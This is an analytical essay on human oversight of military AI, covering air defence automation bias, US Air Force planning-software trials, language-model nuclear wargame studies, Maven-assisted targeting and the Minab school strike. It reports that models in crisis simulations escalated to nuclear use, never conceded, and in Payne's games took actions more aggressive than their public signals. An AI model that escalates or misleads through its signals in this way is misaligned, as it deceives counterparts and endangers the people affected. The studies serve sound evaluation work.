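The cadets paid more attention than the public to what the researchers told them about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they were told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging if armed forces give their crews accurate information about reliability. But people who respond to such information would be misled if it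 overstated a system's reliability, and Patriot's crews had learned to trust their system more than it deserved.

These experiments may understate the problem in a control station. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's label from the start. The cadets faced no danger and took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, but an air defence crew may wait for weeks. An American general described the wait to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The experiments also did not test whether people notice a threat when the software raises no alarm.

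Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Operators therefore need to know which of a machine's outputs are unreliable and have another way to check them, since training them simply to doubt it would not be enough.

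### When is a veto real control?

In the ship example, the officer has 40 seconds between the computer's classification and the last moment to launch. Suppose a proper check takes 25 seconds: 5 to notice the alarm, 15 to compare the track with friendly flight plans and ask another ship, and 5 to stop the launch. The veto then gives the officer real control when a single missile appears. If four appear together, the officer has time to check only one properly, because two checks would take 50 seconds. The machine in effect decides on the other three, although the officer still has the same power to veto.

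Adding officers helps only if they can work in parallel and have separate evidence. The operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre did not correct one another about the F/A-18. A second officer who sees the same wrong icon adds little, and a second radar may be vulnerable to the same interference. A reply from the pilot or a track from a different type of sensor would be a better check.

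Some systems, such as Patriot, let the operator abort an interceptor in flight, which gives some more time for a veto. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case because it thought there was enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight. An officer who has ordered launchers to "ready" and believes that a missile is approaching has to realise that the launchers have fired, find the error and stop the interceptor within its flight time.

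A force could test whether its vetoes work by inserting false tracks into exercises without telling the crews, and recording how often they stop the launch in time. The exercises should also include real threats, since a crew that vetoes everything would score perfectly on the false tracks. Average check times are not enough, because a check that usually takes 15 seconds may take 60 when the radio link fails. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise complex automation at all, and the 2006 test gives that view some support. US policy exempts some operator-supervised weapons for local defence from an extra senior review, but the presence of an operator does not mean that the operator could intervene.

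If there is too little time for a check before firing, people have to set limits in advance. The ship's captain could allow automatic fire only in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, only at objects that match missiles the enemy is known to have, and only while the IFF and radio links work. Everything else would need approval, and the captain would have to accept that some real missiles might get through as a result. These limits would also need checking whenever flight routes change, since friendly aircraft can be fired on even when they follow published procedures, as the Tornado was doing on its return to base when the Patriot fired.

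## Redeploying aircraft and forces: US Air Force trials and crisis simulations

Moving a squadron to another airfield takes hours, so a commander has far more time to question software's advice than a ship's crew has with a missile on the way. But the planning is harder. If an attack damages a base while its fighters are in the air, someone has to find airfields within range that have open runways, fuel, weapons and air defences before the aircraft run out of fuel.

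Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested whether AI can help with such planning in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In Las Vegas, companies write software alongside the air battle managers who would use it to direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each trial in 2025 covered one.

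### The 2025 trials

In DASH 1, four companies and a military team wrote tools that recommend battlefield actions such as attack, rescue or resupply. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts the trials, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. The unaided scenario came first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

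DASH 2, held that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and a military team took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, which no crew could check. The crew therefore depended on the software's ranking, but the published results don't show how often the top-ranked solution was sound. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, which would leave 90 wrong solutions in every 300, though the Air Force says one correction to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

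Robert Claude, a Space Force general involved in the trials, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a plan might use an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

The published speed figures are hard to reconcile. The general said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. This would make the software 120 times as fast. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been citing different measurements, such as the time to calculate an answer and the time for a crew to settle on one.

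DASH 3, in September 2025, came closest to the problem of the damaged base. The software had to produce complete courses of action for tasks such as rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, planning an airstrike, and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Six companies and a military team again supplied the tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

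Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

### Best software against typical people

The 97 percent is one tool's score, while the 48 percent describes the human planners in general. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools. The top score in any group overstates how well the group performs. If six equally good tools each had an 80 percent chance of producing a viable plan, and each produced 20 plans, the best of the six would score about 91 percent on average because of luck. This effect is too small to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but a force buying one of these tools should expect a lower score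 than the winner's.

People also did much of the winning tool's work beforehand. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the tool's developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real attack, reports would arrive incomplete and in several formats, and there might be no time to clean them up.

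The organisers deliberately made conditions difficult for the human planners. They had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, although most had trained only for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners also used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. Software's ability to remember everything is an advantage that would also help in war. But the trial doesn't show how the tools would compare with an experienced staff re-basing its own aircraft between airfields it knows.

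The software did not simulate weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This is a serious gap for re-basing, because a plan that sends fighters to a fogbound runway is useless however well it balances fuel and risk. Ohlund told Henley that the Air Force intends to include weather data in future.

The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable, and it has not published the criteria or reported whether the judges knew which plans came from software. It also has not reported a separate score for legal compliance. The judges may have counted a breach of the rules of engagement as a tactical fault, but a tactically sound plan can still create a legal problem. For instance, moving fighters to a civilian airport beside a town could conflict with the duty in Article 58 to keep military objectives away from civilians.

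The trial is good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, but weaker evidence that the plans are better. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

### Chaining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the tasks from the first three trials in an event called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons or other means to that action, and a third added the support the mission needed. Different companies built the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

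Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. If each is right 97 percent of the time, all three are right 91 percent of the time. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake, or it might produce a convincing plan based on it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends showed a significant acceleration but that analysis was still under way.

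Another round followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which is a useful test of whether software follows current orders. The article includes neither how often the tools got this right nor a viability score to compare with the 97 percent. Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Plans for such problems will be harder to score as valid or invalid, since two competent judges might disagree.

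### The Air Force's reply: people still choose

Air Force officers respond to worries about these tools by pointing out that the software only makes proposals. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". One participant in DASH 3 described some of the output as an "80% solution" that gave her crew a starting point.

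The human's contribution may nevertheless shrink. Ohlund uses "on the loop" for someone who makes the final choices after the computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced the options, rather than for someone with a veto. This is still decision support, but a person who sees only the top-ranked options cannot choose one that the software ranked too low or never generated. Ohlund added that senior leaders might want to limit the machine's part in moral decisions, but that the work was not yet far enough along to say where.

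Saving 18 minutes on a plan could improve human control if the crew spent that time checking the plan, but they could also spend it making more plans. At MASH, Captain Adam Sochia's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. With the software, the team completed five or six in the same time, or about ten minutes each. Whether that is enough depends on the task, but a headquarters that measures success by the number of taskings will be tempted to cut the time further.

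The low human score in DASH 3 also raises doubts about the safeguard, because the people who would check the software's plans produced unsound plans themselves about half the time under pressure. Spotting a fault may be easier than writing a good plan, since reviewers have a concrete plan to criticise. But nobody has reported how many of the faulty plans the crews caught. The Air Force could measure this by planting faulty plans among good ones, as with false tracks in an air defence exercise.

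### When a move sends a message

A viable plan, one that gets the aircraft to a usable runway, may still be a bad plan if a rival government mistakes the move for preparation to attack. Bombers may move near a border to threaten a rival, reassure an ally or escape a storm, and an observer on the other side sees the same bombers in each case. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that leaders systematically misread one another's intentions in this way, and that even harmless steps can start a spiral of hostility.

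Ohlund notes that a bomber mission may need refuelling aircraft, surveillance and attacks on air defences, and that software can assemble all of these. A rival might notice tankers moving forward, and take this as a signal, long before a commander has decided whether to use the bombers.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that the service also planned to use AI for both sides in wargames, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). He acknowledged that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side, and that adversaries may think differently. If planners use such simulations to predict how a rival would interpret a redeployment, it matters how language models behave in a crisis.

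Early results were discouraging. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models.

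### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with later models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender through conventional operations to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

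The table leaves each model's game against itself out of the wins but includes it in the other columns.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. But the sample is small, and a split of wins this extreme would occur about 6 percent of the time even if deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2. The deadlines also came with different scenarios,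 so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The gap between signals and actions is most directly relevant to redeployment. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but in the middle range of escalation, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

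Accidents made signals harder to read. They happened in 86 percent of games, and both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, the simulation had escalated a less extreme choice to that level. The opponent saw the resulting action but not the original choice. A government whose software sent a squadron to the wrong airfield would face a similar problem, because it would call the move a mistake even if it were deliberate.

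Payne's models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions may also have contributed, since a model playing an ambitious leader in a game with a winner is partly doing what the designer asked. In one set of scenarios, the rising power's instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and some models quoted it to justify escalating.

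The games also offer little support for using models to forecast a rival's reaction. The forecasts were often accurate in games without deadlines, but under deadlines models identified warning signs and still predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated. The rivals were also language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a foreign government.

### The same question, five times over

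In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models single multiple-choice questions, written by international relations experts, instead of long games. They started with 151 basic scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

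All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked such a model once would get a confident recommendation with no sign that asking again might produce a contradictory one. Running the question several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

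Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

Actual nuclear use made up under 2 percent of each model's escalation answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons 64 percent of the time. Part of the difference arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. A model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The scenarios, opponents and deadlines presumably account for the rest.

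### Does simulated play predict real behaviour?

There are good reasons to doubt that crisis simulations show how real military systems would behave. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and stylised capabilities, and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In Jensen and colleagues' test, a model could not propose private talks, consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 19 percent of answers. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say it may behave differently from the models they tested. The tools in the DASH trials may have little in common with a chatbot playing a head of state in a simulation.

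So nobody should use these figures to estimate how often a deployed system would recommend escalation. The same objection applies to the reassuring 97 percent from the DASH trials, which were simulations with invented data. Like Payne's 64 percent, it does not forecast performance in war. Simulations can still reveal weaknesses that a buyer should look for. Both studies found that the way a situation is presented can change a model's advice, and a crisis is likely to present situations that the developers did not test. An armed force that wants such advice would need to test the complete system, with repeated runs, changed wording and deadlines.

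### Re-basing within a plan and changing posture

The evidence supports different rules for two kinds of move that a planning program may not distinguish. Suppose a squadron of twelve fighters has lost its runway, and an approved plan names three alternative airfields, all at least 400 kilometres from a hostile neighbour's border. The choice depends on fuel, runway length, parking space and weather, which software can compare quickly. If the software chooses badly, the squadron loses some hours and can move again. A commander could reasonably delegate this choice within pre-set limits once the software has reliable weather data and has passed tests on those airfields.

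A fourth airfield lies 80 kilometres from the border. The software scores it at 9 for readiness, against 7 for the best of the other three, because fighters based there would reach their patrol area sooner. But the neighbour would see twelve fighters arrive within a few minutes' flight of its territory and may mobilise in response. If mobilisation would lower the score by 100 points, the fourth airfield is the better choice only when the chance of mobilisation is below 2 percent. Nobody has data that could distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 4 percent one. The software can do the subtraction, but the answer depends almost entirely on a political estimate, so a person responsible for relations with the neighbour should decide.

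Flying the squadron home the next day would not necessarily undo the harm. The neighbour might keep its own forces on alert, or take the departure as proof that its mobilisation had worked. A government can reduce the risk by explaining the move in advance, but its diplomats must know about it before the aircraft leave. Automating the move could also affect how the neighbour interprets it. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them.

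Limits need to cap the total number of aircraft in each area, including tankers and other support, as well as restrict individual moves. Otherwise ten squadrons could each move to an approved airfield slightly nearer the border, and together they would amount to a new posture even though every move complied with the plan. The software's permission to order moves should also lapse when tension rises, because a neighbour that ignored a transfer in a calm period may be alarmed by the same transfer during a crisis.

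## Assigning aircraft and munitions to approved targets

Software that can send a squadron to another airfield can also work out which aircraft should drop which bomb on which building, and when. If people have already approved the building as a target, the task resembles the duty officer's problem of assigning patrols, except that an assignment that makes good use of the aircraft may put people who live next to the target at greater risk.

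### Fire Factory and Maven

By July 2023, Israel's armed forces were using a model called Fire Factory to plan raids on targets that the military had approved. The model calculates munition loads, ranks thousands of targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023). A separate AI system recommends the targets. An Israeli military official cited in The Japan Times, which carried the same story, said that people vet and approve each target and each raid plan.

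On that account, Fire Factory is decision support, but the account comes from officials, and the military would not discuss particular operations. It also doesn't specify what the program is meant to optimise. A program that maximises the number of targets hit per day would often select different bombs from one that minimises civilian harm, even though both would calculate munition loads.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, covers more of the process. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), military staff use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help staff rank ways to hit them, taking into account the fuel and munitions each would use. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it.

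Maven is now central to American operations. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official who said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. NATO has its own version and announced in August 2026 that the system had reached full operational capability. This military term means that users have what they need to employ a system as planned, and does not cover how often the output is right. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), an interview with the director of NATO's Task Force Maven, presents AI as essential to the alliance's readiness for war.

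The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its campaign against Iran, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said publicly that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, 2026).

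Maven's exact part in those strikes is known only from press reports. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to choosing the bomb. Reports conflict about Claude's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

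### A larger bomb on the same building

Suppose a commander has approved a strike on a military communications building that operates day and night. An office block stands 20 metres away and an apartment block 50 metres away. The offices hold 2 people at 2 a.m. and 30 at noon, while the apartments hold 40 at 2 a.m. and 10 at noon. A small bomb endangers people within 30 metres and a large one within 60 metres. For simplicity, assume that everyone within the bomb's range has a 10 percent chance of being killed or badly injured.

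| Expected civilian casualties | 2 a.m. | Noon |
|---|---|---|
| Small bomb | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Large bomb | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The commander approved the small bomb for a 2 a.m. strike, accepting 0.2 expected casualties. That evening, the aircraft carrying the small bomb develops a fault. The program finds another aircraft that will be nearby at 2 a.m. with a large bomb, which has a 95 percent chance of destroying the building, compared with 80 percent for the small one. If the program maximises the number of approved targets destroyed, the swap improves its score. The target and the hour stay the same, but expected casualties rise 21-fold.

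The strike with the large bomb may still be lawful. If the building controls the enemy's air defences, a commander might reasonably accept 4.2 expected casualties. But nobody has made that judgement, because the proportionality assessment under Article 57 concerned a different bomb. Someone also has to ask whether the strike could wait a day for the small one.

The table shows why simple rules of thumb, such as "night strikes are safer", are unreliable. Moving the strike from night to noon makes it 15 times as harmful with the small bomb but slightly less harmful with the large one. The hour can also change the military advantage. If the building were an office that enemy staff left at six, a night strike would destroy some desks and radios but leave the staff unharmed.

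Even the order of strikes can matter. Suppose aircraft are to hit a road bridge and an ammunition store in the same town. If they destroy the bridge first, drivers take a detour past the store, and the average number of people near it rises from 4 to 20. With the same 10 percent risk, expected casualties at the store rise from 0.4 to 2. Striking the store first avoids this increase, but a program that scores each strike separately would rate both orders the same.

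One remedy is for the program to subtract points for expected casualties. In the bomb example, the swap adds 0.15 to the expected number of targets destroyed and 4.0 to expected casualties. The program would still make the swap if its settings valued one destroyed target at more than about 27 casualties. A single exchange rate would also apply equally to a headquarters and a supply truck. Proportionality requires a judgement about the particular attack, so a penalty can help rank the options but cannot replace approval.

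### Which changes should go back for approval?

Sending every change back to the reviewers would overwhelm them with trivial ones, such as a new take-off time. A better rule is to require approval for whatever determines the effect on the ground and let the software vary the rest. The approval would then cover the target, the aim point, the munition and its fuse, a time window, and a date after which someone must verify the target again.

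| Change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft with the same munition, aim point and time window | No | The expected effect is the same |
| A new take-off time or refuelling plan, with the same strike time | No | The expected effect is the same |
| A larger munition or a different fuse | Yes | The blast may reach other people |
| A smaller munition | Yes, if it is less accurate or the strike needs several | A miss or a second strike can cause more harm |
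| A time outside the approved window | Yes | Different people may be nearby, and the advantage may change |
| A different order of strikes | Yes, if one strike may drive people towards another | The harm from one depends on the other |
| Any strike after the verification has expired | Yes | The building's use may have changed |

Replacing these rules with a single limit, under which the software may change anything as long as its casualty estimate does not rise, would make the safeguard depend on that estimate. If the program's data omit the apartment block, its estimate for the large bomb at 2 a.m. stays at 0.2 and the swap goes through, whereas a rule about the bomb itself would still stop it.

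The software should also compare each change with the plan that a person approved, not with the latest version. If five successive changes each raise expected casualties by 10 percent, the total rises by 61 percent, even though no single change looks large.

A changed strike plan can go back for approval without repeating the whole review. The screen could show the old and new plans side by side, including the change of bomb and both casualty estimates. The decision should go to someone with the same authority as the person who approved the original plan, because a junior scheduler may know that the aircraft is available but have no authority to accept more civilian deaths.

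### Twelve minutes for each strike

Whether reviewers can do this properly depends on how many strikes they have to review. If software proposes 1,000 assignments a day and 20 reviewers each work ten hours, they have 12,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes for each assignment. The table shows how the time for each assignment changes with different numbers.

| Assignments per day | Reviewers | People who check each one | Minutes per check |
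|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 20 | 1 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1 | 2.4 |

Averages also hide the difficult cases. If 200 of the 1,000 strikes are close to homes and need 40 minutes each, they take up 8,000 minutes. That leaves five minutes for each of the other 800, and the reviewers must know beforehand which strikes need the longer review. If 15 percent of the assignments also come back after a change and each takes another 12 minutes, they fill a full day for three reviewers.

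The first row matches the average American pace in Iran, 13,000 targets in 38 days. But the pace was uneven, and The Washington Institute's analysis reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Because the number of reviewers is invented, the table cannot show how long anyone spent on an Iranian target. Staff had probably examined many of the targets long before the war. For those, the minutes available on the day matter less than whether someone checked that the old information was still correct.

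A force can set a daily limit on strikes based on how many reviewers it has and how long a proper check takes. If a check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can approve 400 strikes a day, and the software should not be able to schedule more. The average day in Iran would have been within that limit, but the first day would have needed at least 50 reviewers.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

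The UN mission's findings, published in September, are the main official account. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November.

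Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed sources who spoke to journalists. Together, their accounts suggest the following sequence:

1. The school building once lay inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated them at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.
2. Years before the strike, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site. Others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
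3. Military records therefore still listed the school as a Guard facility. EconoTimes attributes this to a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's review.
4. Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources say they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.
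5. Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. This, too, comes from Bloomberg's investigation.
6. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts, and Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

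Early reports mostly suggested that the software was not at fault. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in a story from The Washington Post, reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings and an internet search could have found it.

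Bloomberg's later account is consistent with this. Maven passed on an error that was already in records kept by people. It is still unclear whether the software made the strike more likely. Albergotti reports that the compound had probably been on an American target list compiled over decades, so planners could have chosen it without Maven. But staff with fewer targets to process might have heeded the warnings.

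The Pentagon could settle much of this if its inquiry established whether the site was on the first-day list before Maven recommended it, whether the warning appeared on the screen where someone approved the strike, and how long that person spent on it. Lawmakers told CNN, Cohen's outlet, that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command had held it since. By early July, intelligence analysts had not begun the usual detailed review of the strike. A US official said the inquiry replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

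Whatever part Maven played, the strike exposes a weakness in any program that starts from approved targets. Such a program assumes that the approval is correct, so it would choose a suitable missile and hour for a school just as it would for a barracks. The hour mattered greatly at Minab because a strike at 2 a.m. would still have hit a civilian building, but probably an almost empty one. A planner who believed that the building belonged to a naval base had no reason to consider school hours.

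### What does it mean that a person approved it?

The Israeli official who described Fire Factory defended it the same way the US Air Force officers defended their planning tools, by saying that people make the final decision. After Minab, the retired American general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not an official finding. Faster processing can also protect a force's own personnel. According to The Washington Institute's analysis, an American general credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

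This defence has some merit. American forces made terrible targeting errors before Maven became central to their work. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If officials can blame the software for Minab, they may escape responsibility for their own records and procedures.

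Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but doubt that the approval means much. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make legal judgements.

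Software that errs less often than people may still put more civilians in danger if it lets a force carry out more strikes. If it halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but triples the number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. The experiments on automation bias raise another concern, since people sometimes abandon a correct answer after wrong advice.

But more time would not have been enough at Minab if the reviewers had spent it looking at the same old record. A reviewer with 12 minutes, a recent satellite image and a web browser might have found the school, while one with an hour and only the database probably would not have. Merging many systems into one, as the Pentagon has done with Maven, makes it less likely that a note like the analyst's will go unread, but it also lets a wrong entry reach everyone at once. Reviewers therefore need at least one source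 that does not come from the same database.

Lack of time is a weak argument against such checks for the first day of this campaign, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack and planners had selected many of the targets in advance. Human Rights Watch's March statement, *Iran* (2026), argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A force might have good reasons to strike 1,000 targets at once, such as surprise, but it could have checked them before setting the date, or left out those with warnings until someone had looked at them again.

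Scheduling software could enforce this by blocking aircraft assignments to any target whose verification has expired. The reported warnings about Iranian targets were easier to ignore because commanders could approve the strikes anyway. Commanders could still get around the block by extending the expiry date, but a named person would have to do so for a particular target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

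The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but this is weak evidence for such an important change. If the report is right, the value of the new checks depends on whether the AI compares targets with fresh images and public sources or only with existing records.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a mandatory pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. No American rule requires either. Stopping a whole campaign could leave troops exposed, and commanders would resist it. A narrower rule would suspend only the strikes that share the suspected fault. Within a week of the Minab strike, evidence was emerging that old intelligence had contributed to it. Central Command could then have suspended strikes on other targets that relied on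 old intelligence and continued with the rest.

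## Zones with changing boundaries: drone airspace and NATO's eastern border

Moving the boundary of a security zone can change the rules for people who have not moved, such as the driver parked near the fuel depot in the earlier example.

### Six steps from alarm to expiry

A change to a zone usually goes through six steps. Software can help with all of them, but its mistakes have different effects at each.

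1. An event triggers the change. Software can watch many sensors at once and react within a second. If it is too sensitive, a flock of geese doubles the depot's perimeter every evening. If it is not sensitive enough, the drone arrives before the zone changes.
2. A person or a program checks the data. Software can compare the track with registered flights and with a second sensor. If it misses a match, guards treat a surveyor's drone as a threat.
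3. The zone gets a new boundary or rule. Software can calculate the smallest area that covers the danger. If its map is out of date, that area may include a new bus stop where forty people are waiting.
4. The people affected receive notice. Software can change road signs and message drone operators at once. If a message fails, people break a rule they could not have known about.
5. Sensors and patrols move to fit the new boundary. Software can work out the assignment, but if it moves too many teams to the depot, it leaves the gate unguarded.
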